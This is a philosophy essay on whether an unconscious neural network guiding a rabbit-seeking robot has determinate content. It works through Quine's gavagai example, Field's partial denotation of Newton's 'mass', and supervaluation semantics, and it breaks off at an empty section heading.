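# Partial reference and supervaluation as models of indeterminate content in an unconscious network

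## What has to be decided about an unconscious network

Beliefs, wishes and perceptions are about things, as a wish for rain is about rain. Philosophers call this intentionality, and they call what a state represents its content. They have long disagreed about what gives a state one content rather than another, and some hold that conscious experience does. If this view is right, an artificial neural network without experiences could have states that carry information and steer behaviour, but there would be no single fact about what those states mean or what the network wants. How bad that would be depends on how much the possible meanings differ. An "unconscious network" here is one assumed, for the sake of argument, to have no experiences, so the question does not depend on whether any actual network is conscious.

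### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Suppose a network controls a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot steers toward rabbits, drives past cats and garden ornaments, goes round a hedge to reach a rabbit on the far side, and stops when it gets there. Engineers find a pattern of activity in the network, which they call G. G appears whenever a rabbit comes into view, and it feeds into the part of the network that plans the route. People who watch the robot say the network wants to find a rabbit.

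They assume that G stands for rabbits. But whenever a rabbit is in front of the camera, so are an undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on the animal, and a short stage of the rabbit's life. G appears in the presence of all three, and the robot cannot reach one without reaching the others. Which of them does G stand for?

A representation's referent is the thing it picks out. A whole thought's truth-conditions are the circumstances in which it is true, and the counterpart for a want is the circumstances that would satisfy it. An interpretation assigns referents or contents to all of a system's representations together. Suppose the network also has a pattern that marks things as nearby. On one interpretation, G refers to rabbits, and G combined with this pattern is true when a rabbit is nearby. On another, G refers to undetached rabbit parts, and the combination is true when such a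 part is nearby. The two interpretations give G different referents, but the combination is true on the same occasions under both.

The rabbit example comes from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who in 1960 imagined a translator among speakers of a wholly unknown language. In the version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a rabbit scurries by, a speaker utters "Gavagai", and the translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit". She tests her translation by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting whether the speaker agrees. A second translator writes down "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". Every answer that supports her translation supports his equally well. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), Quine concluded that the reference of a sentence's parts stays open even after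 someone has settled how to translate the whole sentence.

An obvious fix is to point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes seems to show that the word refers to the whole animal. Quine answered that the test assumes a translation of "is the same as". If the speaker's expression means "is part of the same rabbit as", the word could still refer to rabbit parts. The engineers would have the same problem. They might show that the network treats an ear above the hedge and a foot below it as one target, but this favours whole rabbits only if the network's marker for "one target" stands for identity rather than for belonging to a single rabbit. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor developed more refined versions of the test. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard replied that a translator can always adjust the rest of the dictionary to match. The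 adjusted dictionaries get very odd, and whether oddness should count against them depends on the constraints on interpretation.

### Ignorance, and nothing to know

Philosophers reserve the word "indeterminacy" for cases where there is no further fact to discover. Nobody knows how many rabbits lived on a certain island in 1700, but there was a number, so this is ignorance. Quine claims that the translator of "gavagai" has no further fact to miss, so an engineer who took all this as a call for more research would be misreading him.

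Noam Chomsky thought that Quine had no right to the stronger claim. Every theory goes beyond its evidence, including physics, yet nobody concludes that there is no fact about tables and trees, and Chomsky saw no reason to treat translation differently. Quine replied that even if science had settled the whole truth about nature, leaving no rival physical theories, two translators could still disagree, because both their dictionaries would fit all of that truth. To conclude that there is no fact about which translator is right, Quine also needs his physicalism, the principle that a subject has no facts unless the physical facts settle it. Someone who rejects this principle can agree that the physical facts leave meaning open and look for the missing fact elsewhere.

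The physical facts Quine considered relevant were limited to what a speaker would agree or disagree with under various stimulations of the senses. The engineers have far more facts, including every connection strength and activation in the network and the record of its training. Defenders of the argument from experience say that even these additional facts do not settle what a thought is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) illustrates this with a Martian who knows every physical fact about Earth and still cannot tell whether people think about rabbits or about undetached rabbit parts.

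The Martian's failure to read off the content is weaker evidence of indeterminacy than it looks. Someone who knew the motion of every molecule in a room, but had never learned that temperature is a matter of average kinetic energy, could not read off the temperature either, yet the room would still have one. The Martian may likewise lack the right theory of content, so inferring indeterminacy from his failure requires an argument that no such theory exists.

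Measurements can also fail to distinguish unknown content from indeterminate content. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) treats the ambiguity of a network's state as a spread of probability over interpretations. An even spread means high ambiguity, and a concentrated one means high confidence about the content. But that confidence is an observer's, so the same even spread could describe an observer who has not yet found the content of G or a G that has no single content to find.

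### The content determinacy argument

The case for experience as the missing ingredient runs as follows.

1. The physical and behavioural facts about a thinker leave open which of several contents its thoughts have.
2. Some thoughts have a determinate content. When a person thinks of a rabbit, it is a fact that the thought is about a rabbit and not about an undetached rabbit part.
3. So something other than the physical and behavioural facts fixes the content of those thoughts.
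4. Conscious experience is the only other thing that could do it.
5. So conscious experience fixes the content of those thoughts.

In the robot's case, the physical facts don't settle G (the first premise), and only experience could settle it (the fourth). Since the network has no experience, G remains unsettled.

John Searle supplied the second premise in his 1987 attack on behaviourism, *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person*. Quine had assumed that the objective part of meaning is a pattern of stimuli and responses, with no inner meanings in between. Searle accepted that indeterminacy follows from this assumption and took this as a refutation of the assumption, since he knew from his own case that he meant rabbit and not rabbit stage. He added that if Quine were right, nobody could even hear the difference between the two English expressions Quine used to state his thesis. In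 work published between 1990 and 1992, Searle went further and argued that no unconscious fact, physical or functional, determines how a thought presents its object, for example as Superman or as Clark Kent.

Graham, Horgan and Tienson state the fourth premise explicitly in their 2007 chapter *Consciousness and intentionality*. They hold that what it is like to think "Lo, a rabbit" differs from what it is like to think "Lo, a collection of undetached rabbit parts", and that this difference in experience makes the two thoughts differ in content. Philosophers use the term "phenomenal intentionality" for content that a state has in virtue of what it is like to be in that state.

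Advocates also support the first premise with an arithmetic example that Saul Kripke devised in 1982. Let "quus" be an operation that gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. We then have to explain why someone who has only ever added small numbers means plus rather than quus. If the threshold is 57, we could test this by asking the person for a larger sum. But the threshold can be raised beyond any number the person could ever compute, and then none of their dispositions distinguishes plus from quus.

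Each premise has its critics. *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?* (Pautz, 2013) criticizes the argument, though Pautz is broadly sympathetic to putting experience first. He objects to the first premise because physicalists have written many answers to Quine and Kripke, and Graham, Horgan and Tienson neither refute these answers individually nor give a reason why all of them must fail. He names two alternatives to the fourth premise. Ordinary sensory experience and functional facts might together fix content, without any special experience of thinking. Or intentionality might be a basic feature of the world that nothing else explains, as Franz Brentano held. The first alternative would not fix content for the robot, which has no sensory experience either. The second might, because a basic feature of that kind need not depend on experience.

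The second premise rests largely on introspection, and here the critics seem to me-free readers of the debate to have a strong point.

*Correction: the sentence just above should read "The second premise rests largely on introspection, and here the critics have a strong point."*

Pautz imagines a community physically and sensorily identical to ours, but without the special experience of thinking. Its philosophers would insist as firmly as ours do that their thoughts have determinate contents. According to Graham, Horgan and Tienson, they would be wrong, so insisting on it firmly is poor evidence that it is true. Gregory answers Searle similarly in *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*. He thinks that when Searle introspects, he finds only his own habit of taking his native language at face value. For example, a hunter whose companion asks for a couple of rabbits throws the spear without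 asking whether the companion meant rabbit stages.

None of this refutes the argument, but it leaves a good deal for its defenders to prove.

### How much the argument leaves open

Even if the argument is sound, its first premise requires only two surviving candidates. The premise would be true if the facts left G open between rabbits and undetached rabbit parts and excluded everything else, but also if they left G open between rabbits, the number seven and the robot's own wheels. The five steps don't distinguish these situations, which are very different.

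Pautz makes a version of this point about people. To show that the experience of thinking matters, he says, Graham, Horgan and Tienson would have to show that the community without it had thoughts with much less determinate contents than ours, and they have not done so. His doubt does not automatically extend to the robot, because that community still has sensory experience, which Pautz regards as the source of all determinate content, and the network has none. How much indeterminacy the absence of sensory experience adds depends on which theory of unconscious content is correct.

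The surviving interpretations might be confined to a set that agrees about nearly all ordinary cases. The standard example is rabbits, undetached rabbit parts and rabbit stages. On each of these readings, the robot achieves its goal at the same time and place.

Or they might form a wild set, whose members disagree even about ordinary cases. Gregory imagines two linguists who work on opposite sides of a village, each unaware of the other, and who each compile a translation manual. One night they both talk with the same villager, consulting their manuals after every remark. The conversation goes well, but afterwards one linguist believes that they discussed the villager's religion, and the other that they discussed particle physics. Gregory concedes that he may be exaggerating, and he does not construct the manuals, so the story illustrates wild indeterminacy but gives little reason to think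 that it occurs. Quine's own argument about whole sentences concerns a milder indeterminacy, in which translators agree about every sentence that reports something in plain view but disagree about the theory behind it.

A wild set of interpretations for the robot would have to vary its beliefs along with its wants. On one interpretation, the network wants to find a rabbit and believes there is one behind the hedge. On another, it wants to find water and wrongly believes there is some behind the hedge, and it makes the same mistake every time a rabbit appears. Both fit every movement the robot makes. The second looks absurd, but it stays in the set unless some constraint on interpretation rules it out.

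Someone who only wants to forecast the robot's route could use either kind of set, since every member fits the robot's behaviour. The difference matters when we ask what the robot wants. If the set is confined, "it wants to find a rabbit" is as good as most things people say about each other, and the remaining question about rabbit parts can wait. If the set is wild, there is no fact about whether a rabbit would give the network what it wants, or whether it shares a goal with a second robot that looks for water. Nor could anyone say whether it was honest when it reported its aim.

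To test a claim such as "this network wants to find a rabbit", one first lists the candidate contents, using Hartry Field's idea that a term can refer partially to each of several things. One then works out what is true on all the candidates and decides which of them the facts rule out. The remaining steps are to ask what the absence of consciousness changes, estimate how much the remaining candidates differ over goals, and judge whether the claim still holds.

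## Listing what a term could refer to with Field's partial denotation

The American philosopher Hartry Field introduced partial denotation to deal with a problem from the history of physics. Physicists usually say that Newton's laws follow from Einstein's when bodies move slowly. In a passage that *Meaning spaces* quotes, Thomas Kuhn called this derivation spurious because words such as "mass" had changed their reference, so the laws it produces are not Newton's. Paul Feyerabend defended a similar view from 1962. *Feyerabend and incommensurability* (Ryan, 2002) shows how awkward this view is, since Feyerabend held both that successive theories contradict each other and that their claims are largely independent. If Newton and Einstein were talking about different things, it is hard to see how Einstein could have corrected Newton.

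In "Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference" (1973), Field argued that Newton's word "mass" picked out something Einstein would have recognised. But the word fitted two quantities, relativistic mass and rest mass, and Field held that there is no fact about which one Newton meant.

### Two masses for one word

A body's proper mass, or rest mass, is the same at any speed. Its relativistic mass is its proper mass divided by √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the body's speed and c the speed of light, so it increases with speed. At the Earth's orbital speed, about 30 kilometres a second, the two masses differ by roughly five parts in a billion. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is a quarter larger. Newton never dealt with anything fast enough for him to notice the difference.

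Newton's word "mass" could refer to proper mass or relativistic mass, and each choice makes one of his central beliefs true and another false. He believed that a body's mass does not depend on its speed, which is true only of proper mass. He also believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity. As the physicist Strassler explains, that equation still holds in Einstein's theory if "mass" means relativistic mass. It fails for proper mass. Field found nothing in Newton's use of the word that gave one belief priority.

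Modern usage can't settle what "mass" referred to in 1687, because a change in how physicists used the word around 2000 cannot have altered its earlier reference. *On the concept of mass in relativity* (Brown, 2007) reports that relativistic mass had been going out of use for some fifteen years, and that its opponents use "mass" for proper mass alone.

No quantity has all the properties Newton gave to mass. But if his word therefore referred to nothing, he said nothing true with it, not even that the Sun has more mass than the Earth. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, argues in the same way about an older example. Before Newton, nobody distinguished an object's mass from its weight, so "heavier than" could have stood for either comparison. Field finds it hard to believe that nobody in those centuries said anything true by calling one thing heavier than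 another. No third relation fits their usage better than these two.

Ambiguity in the usual sense doesn't fit either. "Bank" has two meanings, but a speaker who says "I'm going to the bank" normally has one in mind and could say which. Newton could not have said which mass he meant, because nobody had drawn the distinction. A historian could still try to sort his utterances into two groups. Philip Kitcher has proposed something similar for old scientific terms, in which different uses of a word refer to different things depending on the beliefs behind each use. Thorsteinsson (2017), in *Making Full Use of Heterogeneous Reference Potential*, wants to develop Kitcher's account but admits that it has a problem with hindsight, because historians select the beliefs that fix the reference and the scientists of the time did not.

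Field concluded that "mass" partially denoted both proper mass and relativistic mass. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a less sweeping claim than the general arguments for indeterminacy. It concerns particular words and comes with a short list of what each could refer to.

### The definitions

In the standard account of truth, which goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski, a name denotes one object and a predicate has one extension, the set of things it is true of. Field keeps the rest of that account but allows a name to partially denote more than one object and a predicate to have more than one partial extension.

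- A name **partially denotes** an object if the object is one of the things it indeterminately refers to. A name that partially denotes exactly one thing denotes it in the ordinary sense.
- A set is a **partial extension** of a predicate if it is one of the sets that the predicate indeterminately stands for.
- A **structure** for a sentence assigns one object to each name in the sentence and one set to each predicate.
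- A structure **corresponds** to the sentence if each name partially denotes the object assigned to it and each predicate has the assigned set as a partial extension.
- A sentence is **true** if it is true under every structure that corresponds to it, and **false** if it is false under every such structure. Otherwise it is neither.

This scheme treats "mass" as a name for a quantity. Each structure gives the word one referent throughout a sentence, so it cannot mean proper mass in one place and relativistic mass in another. This makes "The Sun's mass equals the Sun's mass" true, as it should be. If every term in a sentence has only one candidate referent, only one structure corresponds to the sentence, and Field's definition of truth gives the same result as Tarski's.

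The table applies the definitions to some things a follower of Newton might have said.

| Sentence | "Mass" as proper mass | "Mass" as relativistic mass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun has more mass than the Earth. | true | true | true |
| Force always equals mass times acceleration. | false | false | false |
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed. | true | false | neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity. | false | true | neither |

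The first sentence is true for both kinds of mass because the Sun has about 330,000 times the proper mass of the Earth, and the two move too slowly relative to each other for the difference between the kinds of mass to matter. The second is false for proper mass at high speeds. For relativistic mass, it holds only for some directions of the force, so the word "always" makes it false there too.

The last two sentences split, but joining them with "and" gives a sentence that is false under both structures. Newton believed both halves. Einstein therefore did contradict him, even though there is no fact about which half was the mistake, and this answers the puzzle about how theories with different concepts can conflict. (Supervaluationist semantics makes a general technique of checking a sentence against every candidate.)

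### Why choices have to match

A year later, Field applied the idea to Quine's "gavagai" example in "Quine and the Correspondence Theory" (1974), which defends the view that truth depends on relations between words and things. Quine's argument about translation seemed to threaten this view, since nothing settles which things "gavagai" is related to. Field replied that the word can be related to several. The set of rabbits, the set of undetached rabbit parts and the set of rabbit stages are all partial extensions of "gavagai", and also of "rabbit".

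The 1973 definitions don't quite work for this case, because they let each term take any of its candidates regardless of what the other terms take. Suppose a single rabbit sits behind a hedge, with an ear showing above and a foot below. Someone says, "There is exactly one rabbit behind the hedge." This means that there is a rabbit behind the hedge and that every rabbit behind the hedge is the same as it. "Rabbit" could stand for rabbits or for undetached rabbit parts. "Is the same as" could stand for identity or for belonging to the same rabbit, if we count a whole rabbit as belonging to itself. Since each term has two candidates, there are four possible structures.

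| "Rabbit" | "Is the same as" | The sentence |
|---|---|---|
| rabbits | identity | true |
| undetached rabbit parts | belonging to the same rabbit | true |
| undetached rabbit parts | identity | false |
| rabbits | belonging to the same rabbit | true |

In the third row, an ear and a foot count as two different "rabbits", so there is more than one "rabbit" behind the hedge. Since one of the four structures makes the sentence false, it is not true. Every rabbit has more than one part, so nobody could ever truly say that there was exactly one rabbit anywhere. But no translator proposed the combination in the third row. The translator who reads "rabbit" as rabbit parts also reads "is the same as" as belonging to the same rabbit, which is how his translation passed the test of pointing at the ear and then at the foot.

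The repair lets a structure correspond to a sentence only if its assignments belong together. The assignments for "rabbit" and "is the same as" then change together. This leaves only the first two rows, and the sentence is true.

Field's 2000 paper has a cleaner illustration, which comes from Robert Brandom. The number −1 has two square roots, which mathematicians write as i and −i. Imagine a community that worked out the same mathematics in isolation and writes the roots as "/" and "\". No fact about the community's mathematics could settle which symbol means i, because swapping the two roots throughout any mathematical sentence leaves its truth-value unchanged. Each symbol therefore has two candidate referents. But the community also accepts that / and \ are different numbers. If the choices were independent, two of the four combinations would give both symbols the same root and make that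 belief false. The speakers' practice rules out those two combinations but doesn't settle which of the other two is correct.

So a list of candidates for each term is not enough. We also need to know which candidates go together.

### Objections to the list

"Against Indeterminacy" (1977), by John Earman and Arthur Fine, attacks Field's argument. Someone who thinks Newton's "mass" had a determinate referent can make a good case for proper mass. Relativity allows more than one measure of velocity. One divides the distance a body covers by the time on an observer's clocks, and another divides the same distance by the time on a clock that travels with the body. If "velocity" means the second measure, momentum equals *proper* mass times velocity. Both of Newton's beliefs are then true if "mass" means proper mass, so proper mass seems to be the better candidate.

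This is a serious objection, but it works by changing the referent of a second word. Newton thought that all good clocks agree, so his use of "velocity" did not distinguish the two measures any more than his use of "mass" distinguished the two masses. We can now pair proper mass with velocity measured by the travelling clock, or relativistic mass with velocity measured by the observer's clocks. The first pairing makes more of what Newton said about mass true, but a body's velocity would no longer be the distance between two towns divided by the time between departure and arrival on the town clocks. It is hard to say whether this drawback makes the two pairings equally good again, and "mass" may be a weaker example than Field first supposed.

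Field's tool doesn't depend on the example. "Heavier than" could still refer to having more mass or to having more weight. Suppose an object on the Moon has more mass but less weight than an object on the Earth. On Field's account, there is no fact about whether the first object is heavier in the old sense of the word. If it had both more mass and more weight, it would be heavier.

Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions help to define its terms. But he argues that this imprecision is normally harmless, because it doesn't usually make a term's reference indeterminate. A loose definition is therefore not by itself evidence of partial denotation. To show that a term partially denotes, someone has to produce at least two candidate referents and show that neither fits better than the other.

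Christina McLeish proposed a different version of partial reference in 2006. Some old terms have one plausible referent but also a good case for having none. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, thought that a medium called the ether carried light. Much of what they said about it fits the electromagnetic field, but they also took it to be a mechanical substance, and no such substance exists. McLeish suggests that a term like "ether" partially refers and partially fails to refer. *Partial reference, scientific realism and possible worlds* calls Field's account conjunctive, because the term refers partly to one thing *and* partly to another, and McLeish's disjunctive, because the alternatives are that the term refers *or* that it doesn't.

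Thorsteinsson thinks that her version leads to a deeply confused semantics. *Partial reference, scientific realism and possible worlds* objects more specifically that the disjunctive account cannot separate the descriptions that fix a term's reference from those that people merely associate with it. The difference matters because a description that fixes reference is guaranteed to be true. If we use "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, we know without investigating that Jack the Ripper committed them. If every description in an old theory could fix reference in this way, the whole theory would be guaranteed to be true, and its supporters could have known that without doing an experiment.

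The same paper argues that both accounts face a weaker form of the worry that no term ever fails to refer. If a word partially refers whenever something fits part of what people believed, even "phlogiston" might partially refer. Field has a better reply than McLeish, because he can require a candidate to fit the word's use at least as well as any rival, including the view that the word refers to nothing.

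McLeish's case still matters for the robot. One might hold that G, the pattern that appears whenever a rabbit comes into view, is just a link in a causal chain and stands for nothing. Field's rule counts a thought as true only if it is true on every candidate. A thought with an empty component is ordinarily not true, so if "nothing" is listed beside rabbits and rabbit parts, no thought containing G could count as true, even if it were true on all the other candidates. It is better to ask first whether G has any content and to list candidates only if it does.

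### Field's later view of reference

In the early 1970s Field treated reference as a real relation between words and things, which a theory of the physical world should eventually explain. By the 1990s he favoured a disquotational view, on which reference for our own words amounts to little more than the pattern "'rabbit' refers to rabbits and to nothing else", and we can speak of reference for other people's words only relative to a translation into our own.

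Indeterminacy in one's own language then looks impossible. Nimtz (2005) remarks that reference could hardly be indeterminate if it involved nothing more than disquotational trivialities, and concludes that disquotational theories avoid the problem instead of solving it. Stephen Leeds concluded that our own words cannot be indeterminate, although Newton's "mass" may lack a best translation into our language.

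Field resists this in his 2000 paper. If the isolated mathematicians cannot single out one root of −1 with "/", it would be chauvinistic to think that we can do so with "i". Yet "'i' refers to i" is plainly true. He reconciles these claims by using correlated choices again. The word "refers" is also indeterminate, and any acceptable interpretation that assigns a particular root to "i" also makes "refers" relate "i" to that root alone. The sentence is therefore true on every acceptable interpretation, so its truth does not reveal that "i" is indeterminate.

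Field concedes that this explains only how any indeterminacy would stay hidden. Someone who recognises no reference beyond the disquotational pattern still needs to know what the indeterminacy consists in. Field answers that terms are indeterminate only because sentences containing them are. If we add "/" to English as a new name for one of the square roots of −1, with no tie to "i", the question whether / is i has no determinate answer, and the indeterminacy of "i" consists in that. He uses degrees of belief to explain what it is to treat a question as having no determinate answer.

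For the robot, the disquotational view would turn "G partially denotes rabbits" into a remark about translation: "rabbit" is one of several equally good English renderings of G. The definitions would still work, but it is less clear what they would describe. Koons (2003), reviewing Field's essays, objects that reference explains things the later view leaves unexplained. A person can be an expert on Bronze Age Greece and unreliable about everything else, and this is hard to state without a notion of what the person's claims are about. The engineers need such a notion too, because they want to say, as a fact about the robot, that it is reliable about rabbits and bad at telling cats from garden ornaments. The 1973 version of partial denotation suits them better because it keeps reference as a relation between the representation and the world.

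### From words to patterns of activity

In the network, a recurring pattern of activity such as G takes the place of the term. G could refer to rabbits, undetached rabbit parts or rabbit stages. A combination of patterns that can be accurate or inaccurate, such as G together with the pattern that marks things as nearby, takes the place of the sentence. When G feeds into the route planner, the combination is more like a want, which is satisfied or unsatisfied rather than true or false.

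Field's structure is replaced here by an assignment of contents to all the patterns in the combination. An assignment corresponds to the combination if it gives each pattern one of its candidate contents and the choices match. For example, if G stands for rabbit parts, the network's marker for "one target" has to stand for belonging to one rabbit. The combination is accurate if it is accurate under every corresponding assignment. G plus "nearby" meets this condition when a live rabbit sits in front of the camera.

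Other parts of Field's account are harder to apply to a network. A sentence is divided into words, and we can use grammar to identify the names and predicates. The engineers, however, divided the network's activity into G and the rest because this was useful to them. Another division might work equally well for predicting the robot's movements and give a different set of patterns, each with its own candidates. Field's definition also relies on a fixed way of computing the truth of a whole sentence from its parts, including words such as "not" and "every", and a network may not have counterparts to these.

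It is also unclear what would restrict how the choices can be combined. The isolated mathematicians accept that / and \ are different, which rules out some combinations. The robot accepts no sentences. Its nearest equivalent is a regular transition between states, in which the planner sets one destination rather than two when an ear and a foot appear at the hedge. Treating this as the network accepting that the ear and the foot belong to one target is already an interpretation.

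Field could list two candidates for "mass" because a better theory, Einstein's, had supplied them. The engineers have no such theory of the robot's states, and this is the hardest gap to fill. They write their list in English, which may have no words for the way the network groups things. Even physicists are in this position with their current terms, since, as Field points out, later theories may draw distinctions that nobody can yet state. A claim is true only if it is true under every candidate, so leaving one out can make an unsettled claim look settled, but never the reverse.

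## Working out what is true on every candidate with supervaluations

Field counts a sentence as true if it is true on every permitted choice of referents. The same idea had been applied a few years earlier to a different problem, that of names that refer to nothing. "Pegasus has a white hind leg" seems neither true nor false, since Pegasus doesn't exist. Yet "Either Pegasus has a white hind leg or he doesn't" looks like a truth of logic, and it is hard to see how an either-or sentence can be true if neither half is.

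Van Fraassen (1966), in *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic*, found a way to keep both judgements. He assigns truth-values in every possible way to the simple sentences that contain names without referents. Each assignment gives a classical valuation, in which every sentence is either true or false and compound sentences get their values from their parts by the usual rules. He then keeps only the truth-values on which all the valuations agree, and calls the result a supervaluation. Some valuations make "Pegasus has a white hind leg" true and others make it false, so it has no value in the supervaluation. All the valuations make the either-or sentence true, so it is true in the supervaluation.

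Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, adapted the method to vague words such as "bald". Each of his valuations draws a sharp line between the bald and everyone else, and a valuation is admissible only if its line respects what the word already means. The definitions carry over to any non-empty set of admissible interpretations that are all classical.

- A sentence is **supertrue** if it is true on every admissible interpretation, and **superfalse** if it is false on every one.
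- A sentence is **unsettled** if it is true on some admissible interpretations and false on others.
- "**Determinately** A" is true if A is supertrue, and false otherwise.

For Fine, truth is simply supertruth. An imprecise sentence is true as long as its truth doesn't depend on how someone makes it precise.

Field's definition of truth is an instance of the same method. His structures are interpretations, the structures that correspond to a sentence are the admissible ones, and truth under all of them is supertruth. He adds a relation, partial denotation, between a single term and each of its referents. We can recover this relation from the set of admissible interpretations, since a term partially denotes a thing if at least one of them assigns that thing to it. But we can't recover the set from the relation, because separate lists of each term's referents leave out which referents go together.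 Field's relation does provide a reason why an interpretation is admissible, namely that each term really does partially denote whatever the interpretation assigns to it.

### Three candidates for one pattern

Suppose that exactly three interpretations of the robot's network are admissible. They assign rabbits, undetached rabbit parts and rabbit stages to G.

| Claim | G as rabbits | G as rabbit parts | G as rabbit stages | Verdict |
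|---|---|---|---|---|
| G represents rabbits. | true | false | false | unsettled |
| G represents rabbit parts. | false | true | false | unsettled |
| G represents rabbit stages. | false | false | true | unsettled |
| G represents rabbits, or it represents rabbit parts, or it represents rabbit stages. | true | true | true | supertrue |
| There is something that G represents. | true | true | true | supertrue |
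| G represents rabbits, and it also represents rabbit stages. | false | false | false | superfalse |
| G determinately represents rabbits. | false | false | false | superfalse |

The "or" claim is supertrue although none of its three parts is, because a different part is true on each interpretation. "There is something that G represents" is also supertrue, because G represents something on every interpretation, though not the same thing on all of them.

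Fine uses this to answer an ancient puzzle. A man with no hairs is bald, and one extra hair never seems to turn a bald man into one who isn't, so a man with a million hairs should be bald too. On Fine's account, the claim about one extra hair is false. Every way of making "bald" precise puts the boundary at some number of hairs, so it is supertrue that there is a number at which one more hair turns a bald man into one who isn't. But no single number is the boundary on all of them, so the word is still vague.

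The position of "determinately" can change whether a sentence is true. "Determinately, there is something that G represents" is true, but "There is something that G determinately represents" is false. An engineer who accepts the first sentence and then looks for the particular thing G represents has confused it with the second.

A supertrue "or" claim also doesn't show that G's content is nearly fixed. If the three candidates were rabbits, water and the robot's own wheels, the matching "or" claim would still be supertrue. A claim that applies G to the world is a better test. Suppose a live rabbit is in front of the camera and no water is in sight. The combination of G and "nearby" is then accurate on all three readings in the table, but it would be unsettled if water were one of the candidates.

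### Links between unsettled claims

Fine argues that we can't handle unsettled sentences by treating "unsettled" as a third truth-value and extending the truth-tables to cover it. If a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red, "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" are both unsettled. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" must be unsettled too, since it only repeats itself. But "The blob is pink and the blob is red" is false, because nothing is both. Each of these conjunctions joins two unsettled sentences, so a table that uses only the values of the parts must wrongly give both the same value. Adding more values, such as degrees of truth, doesn't help if a conjunction of two indefinite sentences must still be indefinite.

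Fine calls a logical link between unsettled sentences a penumbral connection. A word's penumbra is its range of borderline cases. Some connections are internal to one word. For example, if Herbert, a borderline case, counts as bald, then so does anyone with fewer hairs. Others are external, linking different words. If sociology is a science, so is psychology. An interpretation is admissible only if it satisfies all of these connections, so they are supertrue even when the sentences they link are unsettled.

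Field's correlated choices are external connections. "If G stands for rabbit parts, then the 'one target' marker stands for belonging to one rabbit" is supertrue, although both halves are unsettled. An internal connection for G might be that if it applies to a rabbit half hidden by grass, it also applies to a rabbit in plain view. Fine could take his connections from what competent speakers know about colours and baldness, but anyone studying the network has to work them out from how its states interact.

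### What happens to logic

Van Fraassen and Fine both emphasise how little of classical logic they have to give up. Every admissible interpretation is classical, so a truth of classical logic is true on all of them and is therefore supertrue. Classically valid arguments also remain valid, because if the premises are true on every admissible interpretation, so is the conclusion.

Supervaluation does give up bivalence, the principle that every sentence is either true or false. People often confuse this with the law of excluded middle, by which every sentence of the form "A or not A" holds. Martha Kneale, in a history of logic she wrote with William Kneale, argued that neither principle can hold without the other. She reasoned that "A" is equivalent to "It is true that A", so "A or not A" amounts to "It is true that A or it is true that not A". Van Fraassen replied that the equivalence only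 lets us infer "It is true that A" from "A", and "A" from "It is true that A". Both inferences preserve truth, but it doesn't follow that we can replace one sentence with the other inside a longer sentence, which Kneale's argument requires.

The same problem arises once we add "determinately" to the language. The step from "A" to "Determinately A" is valid, because if A is true on every interpretation, so is "Determinately A". In ordinary logic, if the step from A to B is valid, then "If A, then B" is a logical truth, but that doesn't hold here. For example, "If G represents rabbits, then G determinately represents rabbits" is false on the interpretation that assigns rabbits to G, because the first half is true there and the second is false. The whole sentence is therefore unsettled overall.

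Contraposition, another familiar pattern of reasoning, fails for the same reason. It turns a valid step from A to B into a step from "not B" to "not A". The step from "G represents rabbits" to "G determinately represents rabbits" is valid. But if the engineers establish that G does not determinately represent rabbits, they can't conclude that G does not represent rabbits, because that claim is still unsettled.

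The other is argument by cases, where the mistake is easier to make. Each step of the following argument looks plausible, but the conclusion is false for the three candidates in the table. Either G represents rabbits or it doesn't. If it does, then it determinately does, and if it doesn't, then it determinately doesn't. So there must be a determinate fact, and the engineers just haven't found it. Anyone who feels sure that there must be a fact about what a network represents may be relying on this argument.

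### Two ways to supervalue a name

In the table, "represents" changed along with G. On the interpretation that assigns rabbits to G, "represents" relates G only to rabbits. Heagren (2024), in *Supervaluationism about Vague Names Cannot Account for Statements about Those Names*, points out that supervaluationists have a choice here.

Heagren's example is "Everest". Many slightly different masses of rock could be its referent, and since all of them lie in Asia, "Everest is entirely in Asia" is supertrue. On what he calls A theories, each interpretation gives the name a single referent for all purposes, even in a sentence about the name. On B theories, an interpretation picks one mass of rock wherever a sentence uses the name, but the name still counts as having many possible referents.

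Heagren argues that each type of theory gets an obvious truth wrong. A theories get "The referent or referents of 'Everest' is/are identical with Everest" right, but they make "Everest's name is vague" superfalse, because on each interpretation the name has only one referent. B theories get the second sentence right but the first wrong, because on these theories the first equates one precise mass of rock with whatever an ambiguous description picks out. He concludes that no supervaluationist account of vague names is correct.

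The conclusion follows only if a single notion of reference has to serve both purposes, and Field's vocabulary has two. "Refers" can vary from one interpretation to the next, as on an A theory, which makes the first sentence supertrue, while "partially denotes" can stay fixed, as on a B theory. It is then true on every interpretation that the name is vague because it partially denotes many masses of rock.

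Heagren anticipates rewording and insists that the identity should still hold if we write "the referent or admissible precisified referents of 'Everest'". Most people would probably reject this version, which identifies one mountain with many things.

Smith and Brogaard (2000), in *A Unified Theory of Truth and Reference*, deal similarly with E. J. Lowe's objection that supervaluationists must believe that Mont Blanc is many mountains. They answer that "Mont Blanc" could pick out any one of many mountain-shaped chunks of reality, but that "Mont Blanc is many mountains" is false on every interpretation. In the same way, "G refers to exactly one kind of thing" and "G partially denotes three kinds of thing" are both supertrue. Reporting only the first gives a very misleading picture of the robot.

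### Giving a value to what has none

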